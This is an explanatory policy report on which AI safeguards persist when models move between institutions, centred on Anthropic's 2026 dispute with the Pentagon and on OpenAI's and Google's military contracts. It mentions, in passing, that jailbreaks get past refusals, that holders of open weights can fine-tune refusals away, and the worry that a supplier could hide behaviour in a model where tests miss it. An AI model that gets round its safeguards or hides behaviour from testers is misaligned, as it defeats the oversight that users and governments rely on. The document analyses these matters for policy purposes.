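# Which Safeguards Survive When AI Systems Move Between Institutions

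## Kinds of safeguard and what a handover does to them

A safeguard on an AI system is anything that limits how people may use the system or makes its use visible to someone who can object. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for malware, a clause in a sales contract, an ethics review board and a privacy statute. The organization that builds a system sets up many of these around its own computers, staff and customers. But systems move to new users, as when companies supply language models (programs trained on large amounts of text, which answer questions and carry out tasks in words) to armies, federal agencies pass surveillance devices to local police, or developers publish models that anyone can copy and change.

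Suppose a company runs a chat model that refuses to help with nerve agents. The company scans the traffic for signs of misuse, and its customers have all accepted a use policy that forbids covert surveillance. The model then goes to a new owner. The refusals probably still work on the first day. The scanning has stopped if it ran on the company's machines, and the use policy binds the new owners only if they agreed to it. How much protection is left depends on where each safeguard was located, who can now switch it off, and whether anybody would notice if they did.

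### Five kinds of safeguard

Trained-in safeguards are part of the model itself. A language model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine the model's output. Training can make a model decline certain requests, and that behavior moves with the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can change them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset that firms normally use to suit a model to a task. A customer who can only send messages to the model can't change its weights, though a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") sometimes gets past a refusal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), refusals are much easier to remove from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, than from closed ones. Outsiders don't see when a holder removes refusals on its own machines.

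Provider-run safeguards are filters, monitors and account checks that run on the supplier's machines, outside the model. The supplier can switch them off for individual customers without changing the model's weights. In June 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic launched one model under two names. Requests to Claude Fable 5 pass through classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. The classifiers divert such requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards lifted for a small group of approved partners. The supplier is also the one who would notice misuse, including patterns that show up only across many requests.

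Contractual conditions are limits on use set out in a license, use policy, sales agreement or memorandum. The supplier can waive them, the two sides can renegotiate them, and the recipient can break them. Detecting a breach depends on something other than the contract, such as logs, inspections or a whistleblower.

Institutional safeguards are an organization's own reviews, training, audits and oversight staff. They stay with that organization when the system leaves. The recipient may have equivalent safeguards, stricter ones or none. Its leadership can shut down any safeguards it has, and the people best placed to notice often lose their jobs when it does.

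Legal safeguards are duties and bans in statutes or court rulings. They bind the recipient whatever the supplier and recipient agree between themselves. But an agency can read a statute narrowly, a prosecutor can decline to enforce it, and people can't sue over a use they don't know about. A system that crosses a border also comes under different statutes.

### One model in four arrangements

A chat model that runs on its maker's servers can have all five kinds of safeguard at once. Customers send text and get text back, but never hold the weights. The maker can withdraw or repair the model at any time, and Anthropic did both within weeks of the Fable launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after release, which required the company to shut out foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable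 way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the bypass technique that had prompted the order.

The same model can also run on another company's cloud. Amazon Bedrock, for example, offers models from several developers on Amazon's computers. Developers generally cannot get into the accounts where their models run, according to *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) described an exception at launch, when anyone using Fable 5 through Bedrock had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, with human review. Some customers objected because they had chosen Bedrock to keep their data from the developer. Under the current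 terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review what the classifiers flag, but the developer receives none of it. Eligible customers are exempt from storage until the end of 2026.

Monitoring is about to move again for some customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which the monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud account and the alerts go to the customer's staff. This should work well against a thief with a stolen password, but it is a weaker check when the customer's management ordered the misuse, because the alerts then go to the organization responsible. Anthropic keeps some control when its models run on other companies' clouds. Its *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers and the use policy still apply to all traffic there,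 and in June AWS revoked access at Anthropic's request.

An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside, so the supplier cannot reach what runs on it. Newsday reported that Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, since it was fighting a government designation meant to guard against sabotage by suppliers, but the claim is what one would expect of such a network. The supplier can deliver a filter with the model, but the recipient then decides whether to keep it on, and someone inside must install any repair.

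When weights can be downloaded, the maker may not even know who has them. OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025 under an open license and a usage policy. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune away the models' refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. It also warns that some businesses will have to rebuild the protections that OpenAI runs around its hosted products. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with April 2025, when OpenAI found that an update had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and went back to the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of the open models, the larger of which has over three million downloads a month. The paper also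 describes filters that ship with open weights as trivial for the user to disable.

| Safeguard | Maker's servers | Another company's cloud | Air-gapped copy | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in | Operates | Operates | Operates as delivered; whoever controls the copy may be able to alter it | Operates until a holder removes it |
| Provider-run | Operates | Operates, but the cloud company or the customer may do the watching | Only if the recipient's side keeps it running | Only if the holder rebuilds it |
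| Contractual | Operates; the maker can see breaches and cut off access | Operates; the maker may depend on the cloud company to see breaches | Binds the recipient, but the maker cannot see breaches | License terms apply, but the maker may not know who the holders are |
| Institutional | Maker's and customer's | Maker's, cloud company's and customer's | Recipient's | Holder's, if it has any |
| Legal | Operates | Operates | Operates, though secrecy makes a challenge harder | Operates against holders whom someone can identify |

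### Can safety travel inside the model?

Because provider-run safeguards are so fragile, a developer might try to build all the protection into the model, so that it moves with the model to any new owner. Researchers doubted that kind of plan well before the current models existed. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) named the "portability trap", the mistake of assuming that a technical solution designed for one social setting will work in another. Computer scientists learn to value code that can be reused anywhere, and the paper criticizes work on fair algorithms for adopting the same habit.

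Selbst and colleagues give the example of a tool that scores criminal defendants for a judge deciding on pretrial release. The designer may guarantee that, with certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity stays below some percentage. But the guarantee assumes that judges follow the scores. Judges who sometimes overrule them shift the effective cut-offs, and if they do so in a biased way, the guarantee may not hold at all. Selbst and colleagues add that even two court systems can differ so much in their local concerns about fairness that a tool does not transfer well between them. There is also some evidence of this difficulty in industry. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) points to practitioners who found ready-made fairness toolkits hard to adapt to their own systems.

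The same reasoning applies to any safeguard that depends on people. A rule that an officer must confirm each computer match protects the public much less on a street at night than in an office with trained examiners and time to look.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) argues more broadly that defenses against misuse belong mostly outside the model. Its main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A phishing email may read like any other message about a deadline, and the harm is in the linked page or the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, whereas defenses such as email scanners can work outside it. A company can also spot a bad customer more easily by reviewing hundreds of past queries than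 a model can by judging one request. The paper allows exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws a similar distinction from traditional engineering, where a safety assessment of a self-driving car covers the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet.

If the best defenses are outside the model, they are also the ones most likely to stay behind when the model is handed over.

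Cullen O'Keefe replied within weeks, in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), that some interventions do make sense at the level of the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. A year later, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provided better evidence for his side. It filtered text on biological hazards out of the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, whereas filtering keeps it out from the start. The knowledge is therefore still missing when a new owner receives the weights, and the safeguard doesn't depend on the model knowing who is asking or why. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* also suggests that obtaining data good enough to undo the filtering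 might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time.

Filtering training data is an exception to the claim about context, though a narrow one. Casper and colleagues read the research so far as showing that filtering lasts when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. One attempt to filter data for OpenAI's open models was ineffective. Other ways of building limits into the weights have held up badly. "Unlearning" methods, which try to delete knowledge after training, have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Filtering also withholds knowledge from honest biologists along with everyone else. A cost of tens of thousands of dollars may stop a hobbyist, but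 it would not stop an army or a large company.

### Four forms of transfer

"Transfer" covers several different events, and they do different things to safeguards.

An organization can hand over the item itself, as when the US military gives surplus vehicles to a police department or a supplier installs a model on a closed network. The source's monitors and oversight staff stay behind, so the only safeguards that remain are those built into the item and the recipient's promises. The source still knows who has the item, so an inspector knows where to look.

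The source can instead keep the system and give others access. This is how most companies use chat models and how police agencies search another town's license plate cameras. The source still has the logs and can turn the system off, but having the logs doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them.

Software is typically copied and altered. The original holder keeps its copy, any number of others can obtain one, and each can pass on a changed version. Casper and colleagues note that open models are often copied and altered many times, across several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to say who is accountable for a harm.

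Finally, an organization can share a system's data without giving the recipient access to the system. For example, an officer with no account can ask a colleague at another agency to run a search and send back the result. Account checks and safeguards inside the tool do not stop this. The only remaining safeguards are rules about the data itself and the account holder's willingness to refuse.

Together, the ten cases below include all four forms. In each, one organization built or first ran a system that another then used, and there is evidence beyond the supplier's own assurances, such as contracts, court rulings, audits, government reports, search logs or controlled experiments. Lawsuits and audits tend to begin where somebody already suspects a failure, so the ten cases probably underrepresent transfers in which every condition held, and they should not be used to estimate a failure rate.

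The cases range from language models through surveillance tools to military equipment. All five kinds of safeguard are used with language models, and the rules are still changing from month to month, but governments and companies have been transferring the models for only a few years. The record for surplus equipment and arms exports is far longer. A rifle has no trained-in refusals and sends no logs to its maker, so control after the handover depends almost entirely on promises, inspections and law. Auditors have had decades to check how well those work.

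## Anthropic's use limits on Pentagon networks

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, which reached it through other contractors' platforms. One of these contractors was Palantir, a data company whose Maven system the military uses in its operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into more of its work. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company was the first leading AI developer to put models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

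Much of this history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon. The order also describes Anthropic's usage policy for military users, which gave them more freedom than ordinary customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision.

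### What the contract forbade, what the model refused and what Anthropic saw

The two bans were purely contractual. The contractors whose platforms carried Claude agreed to them, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

Claude Gov's refusals are a separate matter. The model had some of ordinary Claude's safety training, but Anthropic had tailored it to government work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead, found in 2025 that it refused some prompts, and Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix this. The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the other lawsuit, noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

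So refusals did happen, but nothing in Lin's order suggests that Claude Gov could recognize the two banned uses and decline them. With surveillance, as with phishing emails, the purpose may not be clear from the request. An analyst who asks a model to match two lists of names and addresses may be checking a payroll or tracking protesters.

Claude Gov had only a reduced version of the monitoring on Anthropic's commercial service. This monitoring gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores or the prompts.

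The main evidence for this is a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He stated that the company's role ended once it had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. Anthropic also could not send out an update as a software company would. It had to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies tested each new model before approving it. His account is consistent with an air-gapped network, and the government offered no evidence against it. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

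If Claude was not used for the two banned purposes, that was mainly because the Pentagon and its contractors kept to the agreement. The court record contains no sign of a breach, but Anthropic could not have detected one. Anthropic did have some leverage when the two sides renegotiated, because the Pentagon needed it for new versions of Claude and, as officials later admitted, had been relying on a single model. That leverage did not let it block particular uses.

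### The demand for all lawful uses

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and their subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under that clause, only statutes and the Constitution would limit how they used it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so keeping Anthropic's bans would have required an exception to general policy.

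The dispute worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports, which Anthropic put into the record, that the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, cited an executive's questions to a contractor as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. A supplier with no logs can learn how customers use its model only by asking or being told, but the Pentagon treated asking as a warning sign in this case.

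Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it missed the deadline, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

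Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, a ban that the government's lawyers later conceded had no basis in statute. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

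### The case for each side

Hegseth's posts accused Anthropic of arrogance and duplicity, but the Pentagon's more serious argument was that elected officials answer to voters, Congress and the courts for what the military does, while a company answers mostly to its owners and can rewrite its policies when it likes. On this view, Congress should change surveillance law if it is too weak. Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Thayer (2026) argued the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepted that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but objected to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

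Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander who needs an answer in minutes would reasonably dislike even a generous exceptions process. It could also be unclear whether the limits applied in borderline cases. Stanciuc reported a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas.

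The government's technical argument changed during the litigation. Michael originally warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. After Ramasamy's testimony, the government argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, where tests could miss it. That is a fair worry about language models in general, including those that would replace Claude. At the appeal hearing in May, one judge called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models of this kind, which left only its distrust of Anthropic as a supplier.

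Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could be so grave. In a January email to Michael, Amodei said the limits reflected what the company knew about its models' failures and were "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. The reliability argument is ordinary advice from a manufacturer, and it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

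On surveillance, Anthropic mainly argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For instance, an agency might lawfully hold many separate records about each of millions of people. No team of analysts would have had time to combine them all, but a model can. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

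Surveillance is the stronger argument for a limit in the contract, because a promise to follow the law doesn't protect against surveillance that no law prohibits. The Pentagon's objection is also strongest here, because the company would be setting a rule that no legislature has passed. Enforcing either a contract limit or a law would still depend on someone finding out about the surveillance.

### Two statutes, two rulings

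The Pentagon had invoked two different statutes, and each led to a different court. Anthropic filed both challenges on March 9.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
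| Court | Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld, 2-1, on September 25, 2026 |

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the first designation and the president's ban. The order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Judge issues block on Pentagon's label of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quoted her finding that Anthropic's "forthright insistence on usage restrictions" was not a legitimate basis for suspecting sabotage.

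Her August ruling made the block permanent on constitutional and statutory grounds. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The usage restrictions had been in place for two years without any recorded security concern, and Michael's memo complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by acting without giving Anthropic notice or a chance to respond. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access if the government had asked.

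Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, not open insistence on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its letters to Congress did not discuss less severe measures, and Michael, the official negotiating the contract, provided the risk assessment, which the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic lost only its claim that the president had exceeded his powers and some claims against agencies that had taken no final action or no action at all.

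The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war.

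In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. They read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as requiring no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also answered the point about kill switches. It said that the Pentagon cannot use models that "remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, so safety training became part of the legal case against the supplier.

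The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252, so both readings of the statutes can stand. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile, because Lin looked at much the same events and saw retaliation for speech.

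In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from neighboring words such as "sabotage" and covers only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking the label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agreed with her and warned of uncertainty for other technology suppliers. CCIA, a trade group, had filed a brief for Anthropic, but its concern follows from the majority's reasoning. A supplier that limits military use in its contract and can train its models to match those limits now has to consider that the Pentagon may treat this as a security risk.

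On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. He based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. The dispute could also reach the Supreme Court.

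### How the limits ended

The Pentagon began moving to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on September 10 he put it at about 90%, with the rest due by the end of the month. The work on Palantir's Maven had moved months earlier. The replacements included models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which had their own arrangements with the Pentagon.

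Even a complete victory in court would not have kept the two limits in force. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment, but she repeated that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and an injunction forcing a military to keep using one company's software would be extraordinary. As far as the record shows, nobody broke the limits or removed anything from the model. The limits applied only to Claude, so they no longer had any effect wherever the Pentagon stopped using it.

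The Pentagon may not have broken with Anthropic completely. Lin's order cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The order does not state any terms for that use.

Replacing Claude took months, even with the president's backing, because other contractors had built it deeply into their own systems. Michael told reporters that, whatever the merits of the quarrel with Anthropic, it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", and that the Pentagon now wanted several. Buying several is sensible, since the best model changes often. It will also make it easier to replace a supplier who insists on a limit, so the next such dispute may be shorter.

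## What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft kept control of as hosts

OpenAI signed its agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Both companies objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to autonomous weapons. But OpenAI planned to run its models itself for the military, so it could keep its filters on and watch for misuse. Anthropic could do neither once Claude was on the Pentagon's networks.

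A supplier that hosts a system can access it, but may have promised not to look at what the customer does or not to interfere. The table compares public information about four suppliers. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI serve the Pentagon. Microsoft hosted data for an Israeli military intelligence unit until September 2025, when it withdrew some of its services.

| | OpenAI | Google (as reported) | xAI | Microsoft |
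|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the filters | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, which must help adjust them at the government's request | Not public | No known filter on what the unit stored |
| Who can see use | OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff, to an unknown extent | Not public | Not public | Microsoft has records of how much customers use, but does not open their files |
| Who can stop it | OpenAI can block requests, or end the contract after a breach | Google has no veto over lawful operations | Not public | Microsoft, which disabled some subscriptions |
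| What the contract forbids | Intentional domestic surveillance; directing autonomous weapons where current rules require human control | Nothing clearly; it describes surveillance and weapons uses that are "not intended" | Not public, beyond a general standard of lawful use | Mass surveillance of civilians |

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI has published only parts of its contract. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI posted on February 28 and expanded on March 2, lists three "red lines": the company does not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores.

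OpenAI supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone). It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other protections around a model, and can update the classifiers in it. It has promised not to supply models that lack safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", though the company does not explain what they review.

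OpenAI argues that the cloud-only rule makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because such a weapon would have to carry the model on board. That is plausible for a drone that must keep flying when someone jams its radio link. But a model in a data center could pick targets from surveillance images and send the list to weapons over a network. The filters or the contract would have to guard against that use.

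OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", which is almost the wording that Anthropic refused. It bans the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since the Pentagon writes its own policy, it could apparently narrow this ban without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must meet those standards even if the government later relaxes them.

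Holding the agreement to the law as it stood at signing would be a real improvement on a bare promise to follow the law. But in the passages OpenAI has published, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a specific date, January 25, 2023. Other passages refer to "applicable law", which normally means whatever law is in force at the time. The unpublished parts may be clearer. Using the law as of signing would also preserve its gaps, including the one that worried Anthropic, the use of AI to combine lawfully held records.

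The March 2 amendment addresses part of that gap by prohibiting the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted that this rules out deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. US law gives agencies considerable room to buy such data, so the contract seems stricter here than the general standard of lawful use.

The word "intentionally" weakens the clause because an agency that intercepts foreigners' messages also collects messages from Americans who write to them, and it can call that collection unintended. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) that this caveat was a "get out of jail free card".

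OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The two contract clauses OpenAI quoted do not mention this exclusion. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract, because it would keep the models from analysts working on the war with Iran. Carson is not a neutral source, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but nothing in the published contract language contradicts him.

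### Whether OpenAI can verify its limits

OpenAI claims that its setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Its classifiers can probably catch crude violations, such as a request to profile a list of named protesters. If the company has the logs, it can also look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic had much less ability to check. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an interview in which Bloomberg asked Amodei about an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in it, which a host with usable logs ought to be able to find out.

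But the limits in OpenAI's contract depend on facts that a prompt may not contain. Whether surveillance is lawful can depend on whether there is a warrant, or on the nationality of the person behind a phone number. Whether it is intentional depends on what the officer meant to do. With weapons, much depends on what happens after the model answers. An officer may study a proposed target for an hour or approve it in seconds, and the text that passes through the classifier is the same in both cases. OpenAI can therefore find suspicious requests, but it would often need the Pentagon's cooperation to establish that one broke the agreement.

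OpenAI's cleared staff could ask how the military uses the model, but they generally may not share classified information with colleagues who lack clearances, who could include the executives who decide whether to end the contract. Under the February 27 version of the contract, the engineers also help government employees set up and use the system, and they can work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. Their job there is to make the model work, although they will learn a lot about how the military uses it.

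The same version has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain who reads the logs and what happens after an alert. The government redacted the whole section before giving the document to The Intercept, which had sued to obtain the Pentagon's AI contracts.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It could also block the offending requests, which would be quicker and less drastic. The published terms do not settle what happens if OpenAI's filters block something the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI could cite its discretion over the safety stack, while the Pentagon could cite the phrase "all lawful purposes". OpenAI would also be arguing with a customer that had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over usage limits.

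### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* described a contract document, version P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The document expanded the prototype contract that OpenAI had signed in July 2025. A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003.

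OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not include it. But The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and none of those it received was marked as a draft.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. An official in the Pentagon's research office suggested there had been "wires crossing", promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow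 at some point. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

The signed text would show what OpenAI agreed to, but neither side had released it when the article appeared. The February 27 version has the same heading about Mission Models, but everything under it is redacted. The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI promised to supply them. Someone could easily have released a draft by mistake among more than 400 pages, though it is odd that the government's lawyer then confirmed it. The Intercept disclosed that it has a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI.

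Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, took the phrase to mean "little or no safeguards", but it does not necessarily mean that. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes, and an air force that bought a model for that work would want the refusal removed. Anthropic also tailored Claude Gov to government work. A model that rarely refuses requests can still run behind strict filters.

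Still, the wording bears on OpenAI's main argument. In February the company contrasted itself with other labs that had "reduced or removed" their guardrails and relied mostly on usage policies. If OpenAI trained a model to refuse less, it would have to rely more on its classifiers, and outsiders know very little about those.

### Google's and xAI's terms

Google reached its own agreement for classified work in late April 2026. The contract is classified, and Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributes the details to an anonymous source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also cites a source who confirmed that the agreement covers "all lawful use".

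The Information reported that Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to contract language quoted by 9to5Google. OpenAI, by contrast, claims full discretion over its filters. Google may still operate its own filters, but the government can ask it to loosen them, and it is unclear on what grounds Google could decline. Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

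PYMNTS quoted a sentence from the contract in which both sides agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. In a contract, "should not" is usually weaker than "shall not". The condition about human oversight may also apply to surveillance, in which case the sentence permits mass surveillance of Americans with proper human oversight.

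Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, according to Fortune (2026). His description seems about right if the reported text is accurate. Someone who thinks elected officials should decide how the military uses AI may not object, since the contract leaves the decision to them. In its statement, Google repeated its commitment to the view that AI should not be used for these purposes "without appropriate human oversight".

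Google can still decide which projects to work on. It left a $100 million drone swarm program around the time it signed the classified deal, according to Tom's Hardware. Leaving a project keeps Google's engineers from building a particular weapon, but it does not stop the Pentagon from using a general-purpose model for related work.

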